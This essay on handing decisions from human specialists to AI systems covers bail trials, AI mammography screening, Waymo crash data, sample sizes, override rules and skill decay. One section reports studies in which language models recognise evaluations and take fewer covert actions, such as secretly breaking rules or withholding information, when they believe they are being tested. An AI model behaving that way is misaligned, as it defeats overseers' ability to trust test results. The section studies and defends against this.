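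*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) provides firmer evidence from a randomised trial covering 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on criminal history and age. The recommendation was either to demand cash bail or to release the person without it. Seeing it made no measurable difference to the judges' accuracy. Always following it would have led to more unnecessary demands for bail than judges made without the recommendation.

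Some outcomes went unobserved in the trial too. Judges who decided without the score demanded bail from 89 of 943 defendants (9.4%) whom the score would have released without bail. The score was right about any of the 89 who would have behaved well if released, and the judges were right about the rest. That number could be anywhere from none to all, so from that half of the trial alone, the gap between the error rates of the score and the judges could lie anywhere within a range about 19 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by using both halves. As D'Amour explains, judges with the score and judges without it reveal different outcomes where they release different people.

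Ben-Michael and colleagues then ask how bad an unnecessary demand for bail would have to be, compared with a wrong release, for the judge to be a better choice than the score alone. For new violent crime, the judge was clearly better if an unnecessary demand for bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrong release. Below that, the data were inconclusive, and the score alone was never clearly better. The data are interim, and they present them as an illustration of the method.

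The two bail studies tested different things, so they don't amount to a draw between people and machines. The New York study compared a machine-learning model with judges at equal rates of jailing or of crime. The Wisconsin study tested a simple score with a fixed threshold that was harsher than the judges. A tool can be better than a judge at ranking people by risk and still make more errors because somebody set the threshold in the wrong place. A buyer should ask to see the results at the threshold she will use.

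### Which people the machine beat, and who counted

Whether a machine predicts better than people depends on which people it is compared with and the conditions they work under. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid, who recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. On average, the participants were 62% accurate in predicting who would commit another crime within two years, and COMPAS, a widely used commercial risk tool, was 65% accurate. Many people took this as a result about the tool, even though the participants weren't judges and learned straight away whether each guess was right, which a judge almost never does. When the same paper repeated the experiment without that feedback, the algorithms' lead grew.

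Experts also vary. Mullainathan, who worked on the New York bail study, points out that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge varies from day to day. The screening service's 8% error rate is therefore an average. If its five specialists decide 2,000 cases each and err in 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12% of them, the best one beats the system's 5%. The service could let her keep her 2,000 cases and give the system the other 8,000, for 480 errors a year instead of the 500 expected if the system decided them all. The gain is small, but she is also the specialist the service would miss most if it had to return to human decisions.

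How often specialists err depends as much on their working conditions as on who they are. They might err in 8% of cases when they handle eight files a day and in 6% when they handle six, so the fair alternative to buying the system may be to spend the same money on giving them more time. A supplier's test could easily make their conditions worse than usual by having them judge files on a screen without the telephone calls they would normally make. A manager who relied on the 8% figure or on such a test would be comparing the system with specialists working under worse conditions than she could give them.

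A seller's own trial can mislead a manager even if nobody cheats. Suppose twenty companies each sell a system that is exactly as good as the specialists, and each runs a trial with a 2.5% chance of making its system look significantly better by luck. There is about a 40% chance that at least one company will get an impressive result, and the manager will probably hear from that one. She therefore has reason to want a second test, run on her own files by someone who doesn't profit from the result.

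### A breast-screening trial and a fleet of driverless cars

Breast screening has provided one of the best tests of a machine in medicine. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and two radiologists read the scans that scored 10 while one read the rest (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

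The trial's main outcome was a good choice because it deals with selective labels. If a radiologist sees nothing suspicious, the woman gets no biopsy, so nobody finds out that day whether she has cancer. The trial therefore counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group.

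The 12% reduction in interval cancers is based on small numbers. The rates work out at roughly 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the true effect of the AI could plausibly be anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to about 18% more. The trial's designers had decided beforehand to accept the AI if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly could. The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI arrangement is not much worse than two radiologists, which is less than AusDoc's title claims.

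Other results are more favourable. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and that both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports earlier results in which radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers isn't automatically good, since some would never have harmed anyone, but together with the interval cancer results it makes a fairly strong case for using AI this way.

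A radiologist still looked at every scan in that arrangement. MASAI tested whether a machine could replace the second reader on most scans, and a hospital that used it to justify removing the first reader would be doing something nobody has tested. The result also wouldn't carry over directly to a country where one radiologist reads each scan, because the AI would have to be compared with one reader instead of two.

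Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It says its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or 55 fewer. That implies about 58 such crashes for human drivers and about 3 for Waymo's cars. With so few crashes, luck could have affected the result, but the reduction is very probably between 85% and 99%. For crashes that set off an airbag, the same calculation gives about 435 for human drivers and 78 for Waymo's cars.

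Waymo published this comparison itself, and it isn't a randomised trial. But the company publishes its methods and times its updates to federal crash reporting, so outsiders can check much of it. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* also describes an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The advantage is too large to be explained by modest errors in the human benchmark.

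The benchmark, though, is an average that includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A city deciding whether to allow the cars should care about that average, because the cars would share the road with those drivers and replace some of them. A sober professional driver deciding whether to take a Waymo home would need a comparison with drivers like themselves, which might show a smaller difference.

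### How many cases are enough

Chance can produce a gap between two error rates. The usual way to plan a test is to accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number of cases that each decision-maker needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For rates of 8% and 5%, n is about 1,055. The screening service decides that many cases in less than six weeks.

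The service needs far more cases to detect a smaller lead, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number required. Telling 8% from 7% takes about 10,900 cases each for the specialists and the system, more than the service handles in a year. If both decide the same files, the service needs only about half as many files in total, and neither gets a harder set of cases.

A test of the minimum size can show that the system is better without showing how much better. Suppose the specialists and the system each decide 1,055 cases, and the specialists make 84 errors and the system 53, almost exactly as expected. The system's true lead could be from about 0.9 to 5.1 percentage points, or 90 to 510 fewer errors a year. At the bottom of that range, the lead may be too small to justify a handover.

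Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. If a system has had no disasters in n cases, its true disaster rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*, and it holds because a system with a disaster rate of 3/n has only about a 5% chance of getting through n cases without one. After 10,000 cases without a disaster, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or three disasters a year at the screening service. If one disaster is as bad as 100 ordinary errors, three would cancel the benefit of 300 fewer errors.

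A record with no serious crashes is weak evidence of safety if few were expected, as Waymo's figures for Atlanta show. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the distance its cars had driven there, and that its cars had none. Cars that crashed as often as human drivers would still have had about a 30% chance of having none over that distance. By the rule of three, the record is compatible with a crash rate up to 2.5 times the human one. Waymo's cars are very unlikely to be that dangerous in Atlanta, but the evidence for that is their record in other cities.

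Deaths are rarer still. If human drivers had one fatal crash in every 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it did better. Waymo's cars have not yet driven that far, and they have already been involved in fatal crashes, including two in January 2025 that other drivers reportedly caused. The screening service would need 300,000 cases without a disaster, or thirty years' worth, to show that disasters happen in fewer than one case in 100,000.

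No service can wait thirty years before each decision, and specialists' disaster rates are often uncertain too. But specialists usually have a much longer history, and the manager knows roughly how they fail. For a new system she has to add other evidence, such as tests on the strangest files she can find. She should not treat a year without a disaster as proof that one can't happen.

### What can change after a good test

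A track record reflects the mix of cases it covers. Suppose a fifth of the screening service's files are complex and the rest are routine. The system errs in 3% of routine files and 13% of complex ones, which averages 5%. The specialists err in 7% and 12%, which averages 8%. Now suppose the share of complex files grows. When it reaches half, the system errs in 8% of cases and the specialists would err in 9.5%. When it reaches four fifths, both err in 11%, so the system has lost its lead even though it is no worse at either kind of file than when it was tested.

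Researchers call a change like this *distribution shift*. The remedy for this simple version is to ask for results by type of case, then work out the average for the mix the service expects. This doesn't help with types of case that weren't in the test. Waymo's comparison, for instance, uses a human benchmark for surface streets and covers Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. A buyer in a city with snow on the road for three months a year would learn little from it about how the cars perform in snow.

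People also change what they do once a system starts deciding. Applicants have good reason to learn what it approves, and an adviser with many clients can find out by trial and error. Specialists can be tricked too, but a trick that fools one may not fool her colleague, while a trick that works on the system will work every time until somebody fixes it. If 200 applicants a year who should be rejected learn how to get approved, the system makes about 190 more errors, and its lead over specialists who see through the trick falls from 300 errors to 110. Tests on old files could not have revealed this problem, because those applicants wrote their files for a human reader.

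Suppliers change their systems too. *Screening performance and characteristics* records that MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara on women who joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022. The results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. A hospital that buys the current version of a program because of a trial like this may be buying something the trial never tested. The new version is probably better, but people thought the same about the old one before the trial.

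How much this matters depends on how quickly the outcomes arrive. Waymo, quoted in CleanTechnica, says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. Average human drivers would have nearly one serious crash over that distance, so if Waymo changed its software completely, less than a month without a serious crash would be fair evidence that the new version was still safer than people. A breast-screening programme has to wait two years to count its interval cancers. If the supplier releases a new version every year, the programme will never have a complete record for the version it is using.

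One partial solution is to run the new version on old files whose outcomes are already known. This takes little time or money, and a service should do it before every update. But the supplier may have trained the new version on these files, which would make its results look better than they are. The files also have the same gaps as before, because nobody knows what would have happened to the people the service refused.

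Widespread use of the same system creates another risk, which one service's error rate doesn't show. Deserving applicants might each be able to apply to three services. If each service has its own specialist who wrongly refuses 8% of deserving people, and the specialists' mistakes are independent, all three will refuse about 5 deserving people in 10,000. If all three services use the same system, which wrongly refuses 5% and always gives the same answer to the same file, all three will refuse 500 in 10,000. That is about a hundred times as many, even though each service would truthfully report that it had become more accurate.

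A track record can also look longer than it is when many services use the same system. If fifty services have each handled 10,000 cases without error, their combined record can be good evidence of how often the system misreads an ordinary file, but it is much less informative about faults that would hit every service at once, such as a bad update, because all fifty have run the same software through the same few updates.

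### Systems that recognise a test

All these problems would arise even with a system that treats a test case exactly like a real one. Some modern AI systems may recognize that they are in a test, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, and then behave differently.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one example of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models had since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

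Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), examined whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, and altered the models' written reasoning to make them more or less convinced that they were in a test. Models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were in a test, and more when they thought they weren't. A good score could therefore partly reflect a model's belief that it was being tested.

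This evidence comes mostly from tests of whether a model behaves honestly and safely, not of whether it can read a scan. A narrow program that turns an image into a number from 1 to 10 has no obvious way to tell a test from ordinary use, and no reason to do better in a test if it could. The worry is more serious for a service that uses a general language model to read whole files, write to applicants and take actions. Even then, it applies less to an ordinary 5% error rate than to rare misconduct, which a test of 1,055 files is too small to find anyway.

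A test is easy to recognise when it uses old files in an unusual format that all arrive in one afternoon. The service can make the test much harder to recognise by running the system on live files alongside the specialists, without using its answers. The system then gets the same inputs it will have after the handover, and the service tests the current version on the current mix of cases. This takes longer because the service has to wait for the outcomes, but for most services it would be the most informative test they could run before giving up control.

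### How the handover ends the comparison

A service can test people and a machine side by side only while people still make the decisions. After the handover, it can keep quoting the specialists' 8% error rate, but that rate applies to the specialists who took part and the mix of files they decided in the year of the test. If the files have since become easier, or if better scans would have helped specialists too, specialists might now err on only 4% of files.

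The evidence about the machine's accuracy can also get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose again that the screening service learns the truth only about people it accepts. Each year, the system would wrongly refuse 250 deserving applicants. While specialists are deciding, they accept 230 of those people, and the service later learns that the system would have been wrong about them. After the handover, the system refuses all 250, and the service never learns what they would have done. It can now see only the system's other errors, the 250 people wrongly accepted. The measured error rate could fall from 5% to 2.5% only because the service no longer sees half the errors.

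In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues could test an algorithm against strict judges only because lenient judges had released people whom the strict ones would have jailed. Their method wouldn't work here, because a single system with a single threshold provides no such variation. Even if a better system would correctly accept many of the people the current one refuses, the service would have no outcomes to prove it.

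The loss is also hard to repair later. As D'Amour points out, a machine's decisions can usually be reconstructed by running it on an old case, but a person's can't. Five years after the handover, the service could still run the original system on any file it had kept. A specialist could read the same file, but she couldn't ring the applicant as he was then, and she would be five years out of practice. Unless the service pays to keep sending some live cases to specialists, its last sound measurement of what people can do will be the one it made before the handover.

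## Choosing how much of the decision to hand over

A manager who trusts the system's record still has to choose what to let it do. It can advise her specialists, decide every file unless a specialist overrules it, decide only the files it rates as high-confidence, or decide everything. This choice can matter as much as the system's accuracy. With the same software and equally good specialists, the invented screening service could make 480 or 800 errors a year, depending on which option she chose.

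### Four arrangements

Under *advice*, a specialist decides every file after seeing the system's answer, so the service can drop the system at short notice. But it has to pay for five specialists as well as the system, and the benefit depends on how often they follow the advice. They make 800 errors a year if they ignore it, 500 if they always follow it, and 650 if they follow it on a random half of the 1,220 files on which they disagreed with the system in the earlier example.

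In a *decision with override*, the system's answer takes effect unless a specialist reverses it. She has the final say, as she does under advice, but the system's answer also takes effect in cases she never reads, which under advice would wait for her. This saves time and still lets her stop a decision based on the wrong person's scan.

*Sorting* lets the system decide the files on which its confidence is high and leaves the rest to specialists. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) describes a similar arrangement for reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. If a report's risk score passes certain thresholds, the county takes up the case automatically. Otherwise a social worker sees the score and decides.

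Sorting lets people spend their time where the machine is weakest. In the earlier example with 2,000 complex files and 8,000 routine ones, the specialists were slightly better than the system on the complex files. If the system flags exactly those files as uncertain, it settles the routine ones with 240 errors. One specialist can settle the complex ones in a year, also with 240 errors, for a total of 480.

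*Full delegation* produces 500 errors and needs no specialists to make decisions. Nobody can change a correct answer to a wrong one, but the wrong scan goes unnoticed unless the applicant appeals.

### When an override helps

Suppose the service lets its specialists override the system, and they reverse 600 of its 10,000 decisions in a year. They correct an error in 200 cases and replace a right answer with a wrong one in 400. The system alone would have made 500 errors, so the overrides raise the total to 700. The specialists alone would have made 800, so the manager could truthfully report that people and machine together do better than people alone, but they do worse than the system alone.

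If specialists reverse R decisions, and a share h of those reversals correct an error, the number of errors is

500 − hR + (1 − h)R = 500 + (1 − 2h)R.

When all errors are equally serious, overrides help only if more than half of them correct an error. In the example, a third of the specialists' overrides did. Picking overrides at random from their 1,220 disagreements with the system would have done better, with 38% correct.

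Specialists can do much better if they override decisions only in cases like the misfiled scan. If they reverse 60 decisions a year and are right in 50 of those cases, the service makes 460 errors.

The threshold of one half changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. Let M be the harm of a missed case, F the harm of a false alarm, and h the chance that a specialist is right when she overrides the system. If she raises an alarm about an applicant the system cleared, she prevents a missed case when she is right and causes a false alarm when she is wrong. Her override helps on average if hM > (1 − h)F, or equivalently if h > F/(M + F). If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, she needs to be right more than one time in eleven, or about 9%. If she cancels an alarm instead, a mistake causes a missed case, so she needs to be right more than ten times in eleven, or about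 91%.

The same 600 overrides, a third of them right, could do far more good than harm or the reverse, depending on whether they raise or cancel alarms. They would prevent 2,000 units of harm and cause 400 if they all raised alarms, but prevent 200 and cause 4,000 if they all cancelled them. A service where a missed problem does ten times the harm of a false alarm could let any specialist raise an alarm and require a second opinion before anyone cancels one. Allegheny's arrangement also favors raising alarms, since a high score starts a case automatically and social workers use their discretion on the rest.

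Specialists may also weigh the errors differently from the service that employs them. Xu models a manager who sees a prediction and can either act on it or pass the case to someone who knows more but wants something slightly different. Passing the case on helps only if that person would act on the extra information the way the manager would if she had it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child-protection agency sees a 60% risk in a report. The agency wants to investigate anything above 30%, but the social worker who would have to do the work wants to investigate only above 50%. If he can learn from a few phone calls whether the risk is 20% or 80%, he and the agency will agree about what to do, and the agency gains by letting him decide. If he can learn only whether it is 40% or 80%, he will drop the 40% cases, which the agency would have wanted to investigate. The agency would then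 do better to investigate every such report without leaving the decision to him. If he had learned nothing, he would have investigated them all, as the agency wanted, because 60% is above his own threshold.

Xu concludes that requiring a human in the loop can lead to worse decisions than having no human involved. But this depends on a real difference in aims, which a service can sometimes remove. In this example, the agency could stop making the social worker do the investigations he orders.

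### How people use the power to overrule a machine

People are often reluctant to let a machine decide, even after seeing it perform well. In five experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), some participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, some watched a person, some watched both, and some watched neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. Participants lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

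*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that allowing reluctant specialists a few overrides each could win them over. Even if only a third were right, 60 overrides a year would add just 20 errors on balance.

In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite of algorithm aversion, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. A manager therefore has to look at how her staff use the system, rather than assume that they will resist it or defer to it.

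Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, and hiring managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, testing lengthened the average time that new workers stayed by about 15%, which was valuable to firms where half the workers left within about three months. But the managers who more often passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, or a yellow for a red, hired people who left sooner. The researchers found no sign that those workers made up for this by producing more per hour.

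The test was useful, then, and managers seem to have lost some of its value by overruling it. But the data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as though she had ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues also compared managers who chose to make many exceptions with managers who made few, so something else about those managers or their applicants could explain part of the difference.

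*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. It compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants, so that judges wouldn't look worse merely for being lenient. Overrides raised the rate at which released defendants missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin.

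The risk score in the Wisconsin bail trial showed no such advantage, but it was tied to a harsh fixed threshold. Angelova and colleagues instead had the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge did. Their results held under several ways of estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they were apparently better at using information that wasn't on paper. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. The worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants just after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent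 offence while on pretrial release.

A service could therefore use each specialist's record to decide who may override. Suppose five specialists make 120 overrides each. One is right in 72 of hers, while the other four are right in only 128 of their 480. If only she keeps the power to override, the service makes 476 errors instead of 700. One year of overrides would be weak evidence of her skill, since her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 69%. The evidence would also be incomplete if the service never learns what happens to people it refuses. She might still be the best choice, given her colleagues' record.

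Putting more public pressure on people who override an algorithm doesn't seem to help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election followed the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications. Some recruiters had an AI that was right 85% of the time, some had one that was right 75% of the time and some had none. He concluded that the better AI made recruiters lazy. But Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the unpublished results that recruiters were right about 74% of the time with the better AI, 75% with the worse one and 72% with none. Recruiters who blindly followed the better AI would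 have been right 85% of the time, so Collins thinks that they overrode it too often. He also doubts that the better AI would lead to worse work if the experiment were repeated, because the two groups read slightly different descriptions of their AI and the statistical evidence is weak.

Collins says that people usually make better decisions with a good algorithm than without one, but still do worse than the algorithm alone. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed comparisons of this kind in a 2024 meta-analysis, which predates all of today's leading systems. Better systems make this pattern harder to avoid because they leave fewer errors for people to correct.

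### Letting the system settle the cases it is sure about

Most of this research evaluates an arrangement that somebody had already chosen. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) instead calculates which arrangement should work best and then tests whether it does.

Their participants, recruited online, judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could look things up, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at a larger prize. An AI (OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access) gave a probability x that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to be *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

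Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the probability x. Anyone who simply follows the AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is higher than that, a person should decide. If it is lower, the AI should. The best accuracy available at each x is therefore

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's probability every time. They were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but each did better on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, which is no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had copied it.

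To predict the results of untested arrangements, the researchers assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the AI words it or what happens to the statements they aren't shown. The accuracy of any arrangement is then an average over all the statements, using V(x) for those people judge and the AI's own accuracy for those it settles.

V was roughly *convex*, like the inside of a bowl. On such a curve, people do at least as well on average when they see 40% for some statements and 60% for others as when they see 50% for all of them. So the AI should show its exact probability whenever a person makes the decision.

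In the second stage, about 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. Under the "stoplight" policy, the AI could give only one of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81%.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the stoplight | 73.2% | 72.5% |
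| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI settles confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI settles confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Sorting did best, beating the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points and people who saw the AI's probability for every statement by 2.6. Once the AI had settled the confident cases, showing people its probability for the rest made no detectable difference, presumably because the probability gives little information when the AI is unsure. Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The largest miss was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that are easy for the AI are also a little easier for people.

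Automating the confident cases wouldn't help if people were perfectly rational, because they could always copy the AI when it was more likely to be right. But these participants trusted themselves too much, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing people's distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided, though this reduced accuracy only slightly.

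Professionals may make different mistakes from the online fact-checkers. An earlier study, which Agarwal also worked on, found that radiologists undervalued the AI but weren't overconfident. Telling people how often they are wrong might therefore help the fact-checkers but not the radiologists.

Asking both the person and the AI for a probability and letting a computer combine them would be hardly more accurate than sorting. The researchers calculated that the best such combination would be right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for sorting.

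Sorting depends on calibration. If a system is wrong about 20% of the files to which it assigns 95% confidence, sorting lets those files through without specialist review. A service can correct this by comparing the system's confidence with actual outcomes, but only for the people whose outcomes it learns.

### When the AI gets better

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. In the 2026 version, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with probabilities from a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. Sol alone classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. The best arrangement would send only 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. Accuracy would be only 0.4 points higher than with Sol alone, so people would have to judge 1,390 of every 10,000 statements to prevent about 40 errors.

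If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, about 340 more errors per 10,000 statements than with no human involvement. An organisation that requires a human decision in every case could have gained from that rule with GPT-4o, or at least lost very little, but would lose a good deal with Sol.

Nobody has run the experiment with Sol, so these figures assume that people would respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. Sol may also be more accurate than it looks, because when the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

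More importantly, the result may apply less well to experts. The participants were members of the public who spent about 45 seconds on each statement, and a model with web access can also find much of what they could look up. A screening specialist can phone the applicant too, so her V(x) could stay well above the system's accuracy on a fair number of files. But the extra information may not help her. The bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them made worse decisions with it. The service can find out by showing its specialists the system's probabilities on live files and recording how often they are right at each level of confidence.

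### When the worker chooses how much to delegate

A manager can choose an arrangement on paper and get a different one in practice. In many jobs nobody sees whether a worker does a task herself, checks an AI's answer or just passes it on. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model what a rational worker would do. She chooses d, the probability that she delegates the task, and s, the effort that she puts into checking. The probability of a correct result is

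p(d, s) = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w,

where p_w and p_a are the probabilities that the worker and the AI get the task right on their own, and φ(s) is the probability that she notices an error by the AI. The last term covers the cases in which the AI is wrong, she notices, and she then does the task correctly herself.

The worker weighs the result against her own time and trouble. Her employer usually gains more from a correct result and bears only part of the burden of her effort. In the researchers' illustrative example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success rather than a failure is worth 14 units to her and 26 to her employer, who bears 30% of the burden.

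Suppose that she loses 2 units by doing the task herself, and that she is too bad at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. If she delegates, her chance of success falls by 10 points, so she loses 1.4 units but saves 2. Her employer loses 2.6 units from the same fall and saves only 0.6. She therefore delegates a task that her employer would have wanted her to do, even though she hasn't misjudged anything or trusted the AI too much.

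A better AI can lower the success rate. Suppose delegating a task would save the worker only 1.2 units. When the AI is right 65% of the time, she does the task herself and is right 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses her 0.7 units and saves 1.2, so she hands the task over and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%. In the basic model, a worker who gains anything from delegating does best to delegate every time, so a small improvement in the AI can move her from doing all the work to doing none of it.

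With these numbers, a worker who is good enough at checking to catch more than about 38% of the AI's errors gets better results by delegating than by working alone. Huang and colleagues find that employers can get workers to check more by rewarding checking, if they can observe it.

The researchers use one clinician's chest X-ray readings to show how real data could supply the numbers in the model. The clinician matched the experts' full diagnosis in 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone and in 39.5% when working with the AI, which cut the time taken by about a third. This looks like the trade of accuracy for speed that the model predicts, but the difference in accuracy is only two cases, and the researchers don't offer it as proof.

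The model leaves out an important possibility, that the worker mistakes a right answer by the AI for a wrong one. In the model, checking can therefore only improve the result. At the screening service, specialists who check harder might make more of the overrides that raised the number of errors from 500 to 700. The service should find out whether its specialists' overrides reduce errors before it pays them to check harder.

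### What a year's accuracy leaves out

All these comparisons show which arrangement gives the most correct answers with the people and the system as they are now. Agarwal and colleagues treat V as fixed, which is reasonable for an experiment that took most participants less than an hour. Over several years, V could change as specialists lose or gain practice, so the arrangement that was best at the start might not stay best.

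The arrangement also determines how well the service can later compare people with the system. Under full delegation, the service has no new human decisions to compare. Under sorting, it can see how well specialists handle the 2,000 complex files, but not how they would now handle the 8,000 routine ones. Under advice, people still decide every file, but they see the system's answer first, so the service can't tell how well they would do without it.

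An error rate also leaves out the value of being able to stop using the system. In the invented case, sorting makes 20 fewer errors a year than full delegation and costs one specialist's salary. If that salary is $100,000, the service pays $5,000 for each error it prevents, and a manager looking only at accuracy might reasonably cut the post. But the salary also keeps someone on staff who can decide files without the system. If the supplier withdrew it, she could clear 2,000 of the year's 10,000 files and help train whoever the service hired to do the rest. Whether that justifies keeping her depends on how likely the service is to need this backup and how long it would take to replace her.

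## How relying on a system leads to relying on it more

Suppose the screening service gives the system a random half of its 10,000 files a year and leaves the rest to its specialists. If the system still gets 5% of its files wrong and the specialists 8%, errors should fall from 800 a year to 650. But the specialists now decide half as many files, and after two years with less practice they get 10% of them wrong, so the service makes 750 errors a year. When the managers compare error rates again, the system's is five percentage points lower than the specialists', instead of three. Handing over the remaining 5,000 files would now prevent 250 errors a year, compared with 150 if the specialists had kept their skill.

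Although the system hasn't improved, the second handover looks more attractive than the first because the first made the specialists worse at their work.

A service can become dependent on a system without deciding to, through a series of sensible decisions. At each step the managers chose the better performer on the evidence they had, and they end up with 500 errors a year instead of 800. But going back would now add more errors than it would have at the start, when returning every file to the specialists would have meant 300 extra errors a year. Once the specialists err in 10% of cases, it means 500 extra errors, and if several years without practice push that rate to 15%, it means 1,000.

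The same thing can happen to an individual. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes a possible loop in which, as AI gets quicker and more capable, people hand over easier tasks than before, so they practise less, their ability falls, and they hand over even easier tasks. The paper notes that there is evidence for the separate steps, but no long-term study has tested the complete loop.

The loop continues only if people assign work to whichever did it better last time, the specialists or the system, and if skill fades without use. A manager who sees the system's lead over the specialists growing can investigate why by running the current system on old files. If it does no better on them than the system did originally, either the specialists have got worse or the files have become harder.

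### Skill and delegation in two equations

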